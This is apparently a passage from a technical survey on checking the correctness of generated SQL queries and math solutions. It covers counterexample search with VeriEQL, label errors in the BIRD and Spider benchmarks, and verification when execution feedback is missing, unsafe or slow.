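However, random data can miss rare cases. One query counts dogs younger than the average age, and a variant counts dogs no older than the average. Their results differ only if some dog is exactly the average age, and none of the databases contained such a dog. Random data can also be unrealistic. In a table of basketball games, a generated row might give team A the higher score but record a win for team B. A query that compares the scores would fail, even though it would be right on any real data.

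The test suite also needs a reference query, so it is a form of oracle feedback, and its results depend on that query being correct. One of Spider's reference queries selects cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000. The smaller number must come first in SQL, so this query returns nothing on any database, and a correct candidate fails the test.

### Searching for a counterexample

He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, search for a separating database directly instead of relying on random data to produce one. Their tool takes two queries, the database schema, its integrity constraints (rules such as "no two rows may share an ID") and a limit on the number of rows per table. It then builds a logical formula:

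Φ = Φ_C ∧ Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ ∧ ¬Φ₌

Φ_C encodes the database constraints, Φ₁ and Φ₂ encode what the two queries return, and ¬Φ₌ requires their results to differ. The solver Z3 searches for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, they form a database on which the queries return different results. If it proves there are none, the queries return the same results on every database up to the size limit.

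The two swimmer queries always agree when the table has at most one row. With two rows, Z3 can find a database in which both swimmers are Kenyan, so one query returns 1 and the other returns 2. But if a constraint allowed only one swimmer per country, this database would be invalid and the queries would be equivalent.

He and colleagues used VeriEQL to compare 23,994 SQL solutions accepted by the programming site LeetCode with solutions known to be correct. It found counterexamples for 3,586 of them (15%). All but two of the counterexamples held up when the queries were run in the database system MySQL, and a MySQL bug caused the two exceptions. LeetCode's tests had therefore accepted many wrong solutions, often because the tests included no missing values. When He and colleagues left out the constraints, VeriEQL produced 11,390 counterexamples, but only 2,754 (24%) were genuine.

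VeriEQL supported 77% of the LeetCode query pairs. It can't handle `LIMIT`, which many queries use to return only the top few rows, and it has trouble detecting differences that only show up with a lot of data. For example, it failed to distinguish two queries that each kept only groups of more than 1,000 flights.

Zhu and Choi used VeriEQL to check the rewards they gave to Kimi-K2.6, an open model, while training it to write SQL. VeriEQL refuted an average of 32.8% of the queries whose results matched the reference on the BIRD database. The rate did not fall as the model improved. In one case, the reference query averages the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averages the prices of individual items. The averages are equal because each of this customer's orders contains a single item.

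VeriEQL's refutations do not show that a third of accepted BIRD queries are wrong in a way that users would notice. BIRD compares results as sets and so ignores repeated rows, whereas VeriEQL normally counts them as a difference. Zhu and Choi describe giving VeriEQL the table schemas and column types, but it is unclear whether they also gave it the databases' constraints. Without them, some counterexamples may be databases that the constraints rule out. However, VeriEQL must also have missed some real differences, because Zhu and Choi allowed only two rows per table and 30 seconds per check. They did not treat a refutation as decisive, and reduced the reward only from 1 to 0.8.

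A counterexample can be useful even without a reference query. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco et al., 2026) describes an earlier system, SQLDriller, that generates several candidate queries, builds small databases on which they disagree, and asks a language model to answer the original question from those tables. A model that can't reliably write the SQL may still correctly count two Kenyan swimmers as coming from one country. SQLDriller used this method to find faulty reference queries, but on 298 manually checked BIRD questions its F1 score for detecting errors was 0.65, compared with 0.89 for a simple vote among four language models.

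### When the reference query is wrong

*SpotIt* (2025) used formal verification to measure how many wrong queries ordinary testing misses. It found some such queries, but many of the disagreements between generated and reference queries came from faulty reference queries or ambiguous questions.

One question in BIRD's training set is how many male users have posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. The reference query uses a threshold of 10 likes and counts tweets instead of users. Zhu and Choi corrected both mistakes. Reference queries also commonly mishandle ties. For example, when several movies share the highest number of ratings, a query that ends in `LIMIT 1` returns only one of them.

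Several groups have audited BIRD. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports a correction of BIRD's development set that took 15 days. In the table, "NL2SQL-BUGs" is an earlier audit that Zhou and colleagues summarize.

| Audit | Questions | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| NL2SQL-BUGs | BIRD development set | 7% |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development set | 27% |
| Zhou and colleagues, by hand | 200 from the development set | 34% |
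| Zhou and colleagues, automatic estimate | BIRD development set | 37% |
| SQLDriller's developers, by hand | BIRD development set | 50% |
| Jin and Zhu | BIRD Mini-Dev | 53% |
| Zhu and Choi | About 2,500 from the training set | 61% |

The audits differ partly because they define errors differently. Jin and Zhu count a question as faulty if it has more than one reasonable interpretation, which was true of 30% of their faulty examples. A misunderstanding of the data or schema was more common, at 58%. (An example can have both problems.) Zhu and Choi also count mistakes in the hints that come with the questions. They corrected the reference query in 52% of cases.

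BIRD's developers released a revised development set in November 2025, but it still contains 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found by hand. Spider's development set also contains errors, at a lower estimated rate of 27%.

Correcting the errors raises some scores and lowers others. Jin and Zhu ran 16 systems on 100 questions before and after correction. On average, 16.4 answers per system went from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Twelve systems improved and four got worse, and ranks shifted by five places on average. The ranking on the original 100 questions resembled the one on the full development set (a correlation of 0.85) but had little relation to the ranking after correction (0.32). Jin and Zhu also corrected the questions, and the clearer wording accounts for some of the change.

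CHESS, the system that gained most, had 12 answers that went from wrong to right when only the reference query changed. In five of these, the original reference query had left out `DISTINCT` in a count, the same mistake as in the swimmer example, so BIRD had marked CHESS's correct answers as wrong.

### What faulty labels teach a verifier

LEVER and GradeSQL both label their verifiers' training examples by comparing execution results with a reference on a single database. If a reference query wrongly omits `DISTINCT`, candidates that count correctly can be labeled "no" and candidates that repeat the mistake "yes". Isolated errors mostly add noise, but when annotators make the same mistake across many questions, the verifier can learn it as a rule.

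The closest evidence available here comes from Zhu and Choi, who measured the damage in a generator rather than a verifier. They trained Kimi-K2.6 by rewarding results that matched the reference, then tested it on Mini-Dev questions with corrected reference queries. Training on their corrected questions raised accuracy by 7.2 points over the original model, while training on the uncorrected set, which was 3.8 times larger, lowered it by 7.0 points. In a separate check, a model trained on uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

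A verifier trained on the same labels would probably learn some of the same tendencies, but the effect could be much larger or smaller. A generator has to produce the whole query, while a verifier only ranks the queries it receives, many of which will share the same mistake.

The GradeSQL training data suggest that faulty labels are common. Tritto and colleagues found that 59% of their candidates for BIRD training questions matched the reference result. Yet Zhu and Choi corrected 52% of the reference queries in their sample, requiring each correction to change the result. If both figures apply to the same mix of questions and each question has a similar number of candidates, at most 48% of the candidates could have matched a sound reference, and at least 11% would have been labeled "yes" for reproducing a faulty result. The generator may have learned some of these faults, since at least the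 larger version of OmniSQL was trained partly on BIRD's training set.

Contextual-SQL is another possible example. Its verifier also learned from BIRD's training set, and the system fell from first to seventh among Jin and Zhu's 16 systems after correction. But OpenSearch-SQL, which has no separate verifier to choose among candidates, fell from second to eleventh, so the verifier may not have caused Contextual-SQL's drop.

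The uncorrected development set is poorly suited to detecting this damage. If its reference queries contain the same recurring mistakes as the training set, a verifier that has learned those mistakes scores higher because of them.

### What this means for gains of one or two points

Zhou and colleagues simulated how their estimated 37% error rate affects scores on BIRD's development set. They conclude that two systems less than 5.09 points apart can't be distinguished at the 95% confidence level. By this standard, the top system can't be distinguished from the next 20.

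Most of the gains from better selection are well below this threshold. GradeSQL's verifier beat majority voting by 1.95 points, and the full selector in SIRIUS-SQL beat it by 0.85. The GradeSQL gain passed a significance test, but that test only checks whether the gain could be due to the choice of questions, and it assumes the reference answers are correct. The 1.95 points amount to 30 questions, so the gain would disappear if corrections to the reference answers reversed the result on 15 questions where only the verifier had been marked correct, and on none where only majority voting had been.

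Still, 5.09 points is probably too strict a threshold for comparing two methods that choose from the same candidates. When both methods pick queries with the same result, they get the same score whether the reference is right or wrong. Label errors therefore affect the comparison only where the results differ. If those errors are unrelated to the methods, they will tend to shrink a real difference rather than create a false one.

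Errors are more worrying when they favor one method over another. A verifier trained on BIRD's labels can gain by learning how BIRD's annotators write queries. Majority voting involves no such training, although the generator that produces its candidates may have been trained on those labels. A two-point gain is therefore better evidence when the verifier was not trained on BIRD, or when the gain also appears on corrected questions.

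The executability check produced much larger gains, raising pairwise accuracy on SQL by 14 to 29 points. These gains are safer because a query that can't run is useless regardless of the reference query.

### Wrong solutions that pass in mathematics

A mathematical program can also produce the right answer through faulty reasoning. In the Tylenol problem, multiplying 375 mg by the sum of two tablets and six hours gives the correct answer of 3,000, although adding tablets to hours makes no sense. Cobbe and colleagues' labeling method would mark such a solution as correct.

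Changing the numbers exposes the mistake, much as adding a Kenyan swimmer does in the SQL example. If James takes the tablets every four hours, the right answer is 4,500 mg, but the faulty method gives 375 × (2 + 4) = 2,250 mg. Like the SQL test suites, this check needs a trusted solution for comparison.

Substituting answers back into an equation can show that every listed number is a root, but not that the list is complete. Zou and colleagues give the example of a solution that finds the roots 2 and −1. A program that substitutes them reports success because both satisfy the equation, but the solution has missed −2, the other root of x² = 4. This would happen with an equation such as (x² − 4)(x + 1) = 0. A check for completeness, such as AGPV's, has to solve the equation independently or show that no other roots exist.

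Errors are hardest to catch when the checking program shares them with the solution. Suppose a problem asks for the total daily dose when someone takes two 375 mg tablets every six hours. A solution that treats two tablets as the whole day's supply and divides them over six hours gets 125 mg. A program that translates this solution into code computes `2 * 375 / 6`, gets 125 and accepts the answer. A program written from the problem alone might instead add up the doses over 24 hours and get 3,000 mg. But if the same model writes that program, it may well misread the problem in the same way.

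In the studies described earlier, wrong solutions passed PROVE's test 33.9% of the time on GSM8K, AGPV's first check 22% of the time on competition problems, and T1's filter with a small critic about 8% of the time on MATH. These rates don't show which method is best, because the problems and the models that solved them differed too much. T1's wrong solutions came from a one-billion-parameter model and probably contained more obvious mistakes.

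A user mainly wants to know how many of the accepted answers are wrong, which also depends on how good the generator is. Let c be the share of solutions that are correct, a the share of correct solutions that pass, and f the share of wrong solutions that pass. Then

share of accepted solutions that are wrong = (1 − c)f / (ca + (1 − c)f)

PROVE's rates on GSM8K were a = 0.973 and f = 0.339. The table shows what they would imply for generators of different quality.

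| Correct before checking | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 20% | 58% |

The same check that leaves few errors on easy problems would pass mostly wrong answers on hard ones. The last two figures are probably optimistic, because they are based on a constant f, and shared misreadings probably become more common as problems get harder.

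## Where feedback is missing, unsafe or too slow

Benchmarks provide a database, unlimited runs and an answer key. In other settings, at least one of these is often missing. Execution feedback also adds delay, uses computing power and requires a safe environment, according to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026). Privacy rules or statements that change data can make it impossible to use.

### No answer key

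Oracle feedback requires a known answer, so it is unavailable for new questions. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much published gains from self-correction had depended on oracle feedback. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched the known one. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

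| Model and benchmark | First answer | Corrected with answer key | Corrected without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |

The answer key prevents correct answers from being revised, so accuracy cannot fall, even if the revisions are guesses. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question. Someone who initially got 75.8% right and then guessed twice among the untried options would fix half of the mistakes on average and reach 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, only slightly higher, so its gain is little evidence that it could find its own errors.

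Without the answer key, a system still has error messages, returned values and agreement among candidates. Agreement alone can raise accuracy substantially. In a separate test on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that voting among nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%. This is higher than the 84.3% from correction with the answer key, although the two tests used different versions of the model.

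A complete set of tests would also reveal wrong candidates, but someone has to write it. Even one reference query per question can take a lot of work on a commercial data warehouse. *EviLink* (2026) started from 547 questions about data in Snowflake and ended with 517 reference queries. A coding agent had to write 407 of these, using live access to the database, as many attempts as it needed and the official answers, which a company would not have for a new question.

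### No access to the data

A hospital may want to use a remote language model without letting the model's provider see patient records. The remote verifier then receives neither error messages nor query results. Even if the provider has no access to the database, the prompt can still reveal private information. *MaskSQL* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that contains the table name "Patients", the column name "hiv_status" and the value "positive". MaskSQL replaces such words with abstract ones before the prompt leaves the hospital.

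The hospital can still run the query itself and tell the remote verifier only whether it ran without an error. That preserves the executability check, which produced most of the gain for SQL in the 2024 experiments. Full error messages are riskier because they can contain table names or values.

Another option is to run the model where the data is stored. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes a traffic-crash analysis system that runs the model and processes results locally. It executes queries inside an agency's own database environment and returns errors to the model for revision. This keeps all the observations available, but limits the agency to models it can run itself.

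When users may see only part of a database, an executability check can miss queries that the model should have refused to write. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested leaving forbidden columns out of the prompt, using BIRD data, and found that models then accessed those columns much less often. But when a question needed a forbidden column, models tended to use a permitted column or invent a new one instead of refusing. An invented column causes an error, but a query with a permitted substitute runs normally and returns rows, so it passes the check.

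Missing data also makes it harder to write the query. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) lets GPT-4o run up to five small queries to look at stored values before writing its answer. Such a query might reveal that the database stores California as "CA". Without these queries, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 62.1% on BIRD and from 77.7% to 73.8% on Spider. Accuracy would probably fall further with no database access at all, because the version without these queries could still run its finished query and react to errors.

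### Statements that change data

Spider and BIRD test only queries that read data, so their accuracy figures don't cover statements that add, change or delete rows. Suppose a user wants to delete all Icelandic swimmers from the three-row table used earlier. There are none, so the correct statement deletes nothing. A wrong statement with the condition `nationality LIKE '%land'` deletes Anna, who is from Poland, and reports one deleted row, which looks more like success than zero.

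Running several candidates to compare them adds another problem, because each one can change the data the next one runs on. If two identical statements both use the wrong condition, the first deletes Anna and returns a count of one row, while the second matches no rows and returns zero. Majority voting would treat these results as a disagreement, so every candidate needs to start from the same data.

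A statement that changes data can be tested on a copy of the database, as long as someone restores the copy after each run. Many databases can also run a statement inside a transaction and then undo it. For a simple deletion, a `SELECT` with the same condition shows which rows it would delete. None of these methods covers effects outside the database, such as an email that a change triggers. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) point out that a failed attempt may already have changed an outside system in ways that are only partly visible.

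The crash-analysis system avoids the issue by allowing only queries that read data. It checks this before accepting a query and again before running it, and it limits the running time and the number of returned rows. These checks protect the data, but they don't establish that a query retrieves the right data.

### Slow and metered queries

Chen and colleagues found that a single query on some BIRD databases could run for more than ten minutes, so they fetched only the first five rows of each result and stopped any query after 60 seconds.

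A preview of the first five rows of a query's result can hide an error. Suppose a user asks for a list of the swimmers' nationalities without repeats. The correct query uses `SELECT DISTINCT nationality`, but `SELECT nationality` can produce the same preview if the first five swimmers come from five different countries. A five-row preview also can't show whether a query for the ten fastest swimmers stops at ten. If a query doesn't specify an order, the database may return any five rows first, so two equivalent queries can produce different previews.

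Fetching fewer rows doesn't always save much time. A query that counts or sorts a million rows has to process all of them before it returns the first row. Fetching fewer rows may not save much money either, because some cloud databases charge for the amount of data a query reads, however few rows it returns.

The 60-second limit also removes information, since a query that times out may be wrong or merely slow. This hardly mattered for Chen and colleagues because BIRD's official scoring script has the same limit, so a correct query that took longer would have failed anyway. But in a company, a monthly report may reasonably take ten minutes to run. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) records timeouts separately and lets its verifier answer "Inconclusive".

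When running every candidate query takes too much time or computation, a system can compare the queries' text instead. Entezari Maleki and colleagues used agreement among sampled queries as a confidence score. They grouped queries by the results they return, by the tables, columns and constants they use, or by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each query). The table shows how well each score separated right from wrong queries on BIRD, as AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance.

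| Generator | Same result | Same tables, columns and constants | Similar embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.4 | 64.5 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 66.5 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.2 | 70.1 | 67.2 |

Grouping queries by their tables, columns and constants instead of their results lowered scores by 1.1 to 3.3 points on BIRD and 1.6 to 5.9 on Spider, a modest loss for a method that doesn't run the queries. But the method can't distinguish `COUNT(nationality)` from `COUNT(DISTINCT nationality)`, because both use the same table and column.

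Both kinds of agreement did better than asking the model how confident it was. GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 59.5 on BIRD after it reasoned step by step, and 63.2 when it also saw the query's result. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, seeing the result added only 0.6 points. If each run costs money, using runs to compare candidates seems more useful than using them to show models like these a single result.

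### Unfinished queries and prose plans

A query that stops mid-clause usually can't run, so a verifier has no error message or result to judge it by. Chen and colleagues got around this by having the generator finish each partial program, which made tree search very slow. They left out prose plans for mathematics because turning prose into code can introduce new mistakes.

Rewriting a SQL query with common table expressions, which are named intermediate tables defined before the final `SELECT`, can make its parts runnable. The first table's definition is a complete query, so the database can run it by itself. The database can run each later definition together with those it depends on.

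*Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026) instead leaves uncertain parts of the query open. For each part, a language model proposes possible meanings, runs a small separate query to distinguish between them, and fills in the one that the result supports. The unfinished query never has to run, but the method still needs access to the database.

### Checking the text of a query

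A database can check whether a query is valid without producing its result. The `EXPLAIN` command parses the query and returns the plan for running it. This catches syntax errors and unknown tables or columns while reading few or no rows.

For Spider and BIRD, this probably recovers most of what the executability check provides. Both use SQLite, which is lenient about data types, so most failures come from syntax or wrong names. Chen and colleagues did not test a version of their check that only parsed the queries.

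Tian and Zhang add rules that connect words in the question to parts of the query. For example, if the question says "different", the query should contain `DISTINCT` or `GROUP BY`, and if it says "how many", the query should contain a count. Among the five swimmer queries from the start, `EXPLAIN` rejects D because there is no `country` column. The counting rule rejects C, which only lists nationalities, and the rule for "different" rejects B, the wrong query that the invented verifier scored highest. This leaves only the two correct queries, without the database having to count anything.

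But B failed only because of how the question happened to be worded. If the user had asked "How many countries do the swimmers come from?", no rule would have required `DISTINCT`, and B would have passed.

The table shows how replacing or removing these checks affected accuracy with GPT-4o, in percent.

| Version of PV-SQL | BIRD | Mini-Dev | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 65.1 | 63.8 | 77.7 |
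| No checking or repair | 61.8 | 60.8 | 77.0 |
| Language model instead of rules | 59.1 | 53.8 | 76.9 |

On BIRD, having a language model check the query was worse than not checking, presumably because the model flagged correct queries, which the system then tried to repair. The rules rarely flag correct queries, since 99.4% of BIRD's reference queries satisfy them, but that figure does not measure how many mistakes the rules miss. The system also ran each query to look for errors, so the 3.3-point gain on BIRD does not come from the rules alone.

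Systems that are allowed to run brief database queries can check more. In *Reward Blindness*, Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed published results for nine automatic checks, such as whether a condition matches no rows. Together, the checks found 45.5% to 59.6% of the semantic errors that four text-to-SQL systems made on BIRD, in about 30 milliseconds per query and without calling a language model. Their warnings are less reliable than error messages. For one check, which looks for unnecessary joins, as few as 45.9% of the flagged queries were wrong. A verifier could use such a warning to lower a query's score, but shouldn't discard the query because of it.

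### Sandboxes and invented data

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a query can do no harm. If privacy is the obstacle, the sandbox can hold invented data with the same tables and columns as the real database. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* tests queries this way, with read-only access and a time limit. If the verifier finds that a query does not match the business definition it should follow, it returns an example that others can rerun. If it finds no mismatch, it reports "Not Refuted" and lists the cases it covered.

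Small databases can also be more informative than the real one. *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (2026) describes two queries meant to find the active school district with the highest average reading score. One returns Santa Cruz County Office of Education and the other Palo Alto Unified. Both answers are believable, and a language model can't tell which is right without the underlying scores. There are too many scores to include in a prompt, but the prompt can include a small database on which the two queries disagree, like those SQLDriller builds.

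Invented data test a query's logic but not its assumptions about what the real database contains. If the invented table spells out "California", a query that looks for "California" will pass, then find nothing in a real table that uses "CA". Such mistakes are common. Tian and Zhang used GPT-4o to sort the failures of six models on BIRD, and it classified 41.3% as misunderstandings of the database. Its classifications were right in 88 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. Listing the permitted values for each column would help if privacy rules allow it.

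### Verifiers and rewards that don't run the query

A verifier trained on execution results, such as GradeSQL's, can judge new queries without running them, though training still requires a database. *TraceSQL* tested this approach on BIRD databases that its verifier had not seen in training. That verifier's AUROC was 64.5%, compared with 58.3% for GradeSQL's 7-billion-parameter verifier on the same queries.

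Both figures are fairly close to chance. GradeSQL's verifier still beat majority voting when choosing among candidates for the same question. Accepting or rejecting single queries is probably harder because the verifier's scores must also be comparable across easy and difficult questions. Such a verifier can therefore be useful for ranking candidates but not reliable enough to approve the top-ranked one.

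TraceSQL saves database time but not model calls. Only ten of its 67 features come directly from parsing the SQL, and the rest come from language models.

Training a generator by reinforcement learning also takes many database runs, because each query it writes needs a reward. *Graph-Reward-SQL* (Weng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces these runs with a comparison of query structures, which requires the schema but no data. It converts the generated query and the reference query into graphs of operations such as filtering and joining. A small neural network, based on the one in *Towards Database-Free Text-to-SQL Evaluation*, then estimates whether the two queries do the same thing.

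They compared this reward with ordinary execution and with a language model that scores a query from the question alone. The last two columns show the accuracy of a 6.7-billion-parameter generator after training on Spider, measured with test suites like those of Zhong and colleagues.

| Reward | Needs reference query | AUROC on BIRD pairs | Seconds per query | BIRD accuracy | Spider accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
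| None | – | – | – | 21.7 | 69.1 |
| Execution | yes | 92.7 | 1.088 | 26.7 | 71.7 |
| Graph comparison | yes | 94.1 | 0.023 | 26.1 | 72.4 |
| Language model | no | 84.8 | 0.095 | 22.2 | 68.0 |

The graph comparison was 47 times faster than execution and trained the generator about equally well. It was also slightly better at recognizing equivalent queries, because execution accepts some wrong queries that happen to return the right result.

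However, it needs a reference query, so it can't score answers to new questions. Only the language model could do that, but training with its scores barely improved accuracy on BIRD and lowered it on Spider. Without access to the database, most of the improvement came from the reference query.

Weng and colleagues also rewarded the generator after each intermediate table, which raised a smaller model's BIRD accuracy by 1.6 points. They report a gain of 5.87 points from these rewards, but that figure includes an increase from 16.1% to 20.4% that came from changing the examples used before reinforcement learning.

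### Predicting what code will do

If a program can't run, a model might predict its output. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this for short Python programs. They ran the programs in an interpreter and recorded every step. During training, the model had to predict the final output and answer questions about the steps, such as which line would run next or what value a variable would have. Its reward was

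R = 2[(1 − α) · R_output + α · R_steps]

R_output is 1 if the predicted output is correct and 0 otherwise. R_steps is the share of questions about the steps that the model answered correctly. The two parts counted equally (α = 0.5).

On CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, the share of correctly predicted outputs rose from 61.0% to 85.6%. A version trained only on inputs and outputs reached 83.5%, so the questions about intermediate steps added about two points. They added more to the average across all the code-understanding tests, which was 80.8% with them and 76.3% without.

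Tang and colleagues did not use the predictions to choose among candidates, so it is unknown how much the predictions would help a verifier. About one in seven predictions on CRUXEval was still wrong. There is little reason to accept that error rate for grade-school math problems, because a real interpreter runs the short programs that solve them almost instantly.

The result of a SQL query depends on the rows, so a model that hasn't seen them can't know how many nationalities a table contains, however well it understands SQL. *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025) describes a model that wrote a query to look up a bowler's ID and then made up the result instead of waiting for it. The model continued with ID 14, but the query would have returned 8. A verifier that received the invented ID as an observation would be judging the query on false evidence.

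Prediction makes more sense when a run takes a long time and the outcome depends largely on the code. *MLE-World* (2026) uses a model to predict what the program for a machine-learning experiment will print. The model receives the program and information about the data, the available libraries and the time limit.

### Reviewing code before its only run

LeVine and colleagues studied programs that call outside tools and may run only once. A language model first writes a checklist from the task and the tools' documentation. It covers whether the program calls the right tools, passes valid arguments, uses values that really come from earlier calls, and returns its answer in the right form. The model scores the program against the checklist from 1 to 10 and explains each failure, and the generator revises the program. After at most five rounds, the best version runs.

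In one example, a program passes "-pool" as a preference when booking to exclude hotels with pools, but the tool doesn't accept that value. The call would run without an error, so the system would not detect the mistake. The checklist catches it, and the revised program filters out hotels with pools after the call instead.

The table shows the average success rate of seven models on M3ToolEval, a benchmark whose tasks combine several tools.

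| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One program, no review | 0.62 |
| Revision after free-form criticism | 0.64 |
| Best of five programs, chosen with a checklist | 0.69 |
| Revision after real runs | 0.74 |
| Revision with the same checklist for every task | 0.78 |
| Revision with a checklist written for the task | 0.86 |

Reviewing the code thus worked better than running it, but the method that used real runs revised a program only after an error, and most mistakes didn't cause one. A verifier that also examined the returned values might have done better. Review was also slower, taking 30 seconds per task with GPT-4.1, compared with 3.1 seconds for revision after real runs.

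The checklist mattered more than the number of attempts. Free-form criticism lowered the success rate for five of the seven models, as the language-model check had hurt PV-SQL. GPT-4.1 did about as well with a Claude model as its reviewer (0.86) as when it reviewed its own programs (0.85), so the models were not just approving their own work.

LeVine and colleagues did not test the method on SQL, and it brought no clear gain on a benchmark where most tasks need only one tool call. It may therefore help more with queries that join several tables than with simple ones. It also relies on accurate documentation. It kept an advantage when descriptions were shortened, but did worse than the alternatives when parameter names were wrong. The equivalent in SQL would be a schema description that lists a column under an outdated name. Running the query would reveal the mistake immediately, but a reviewer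 using the same description would still call for the wrong name.
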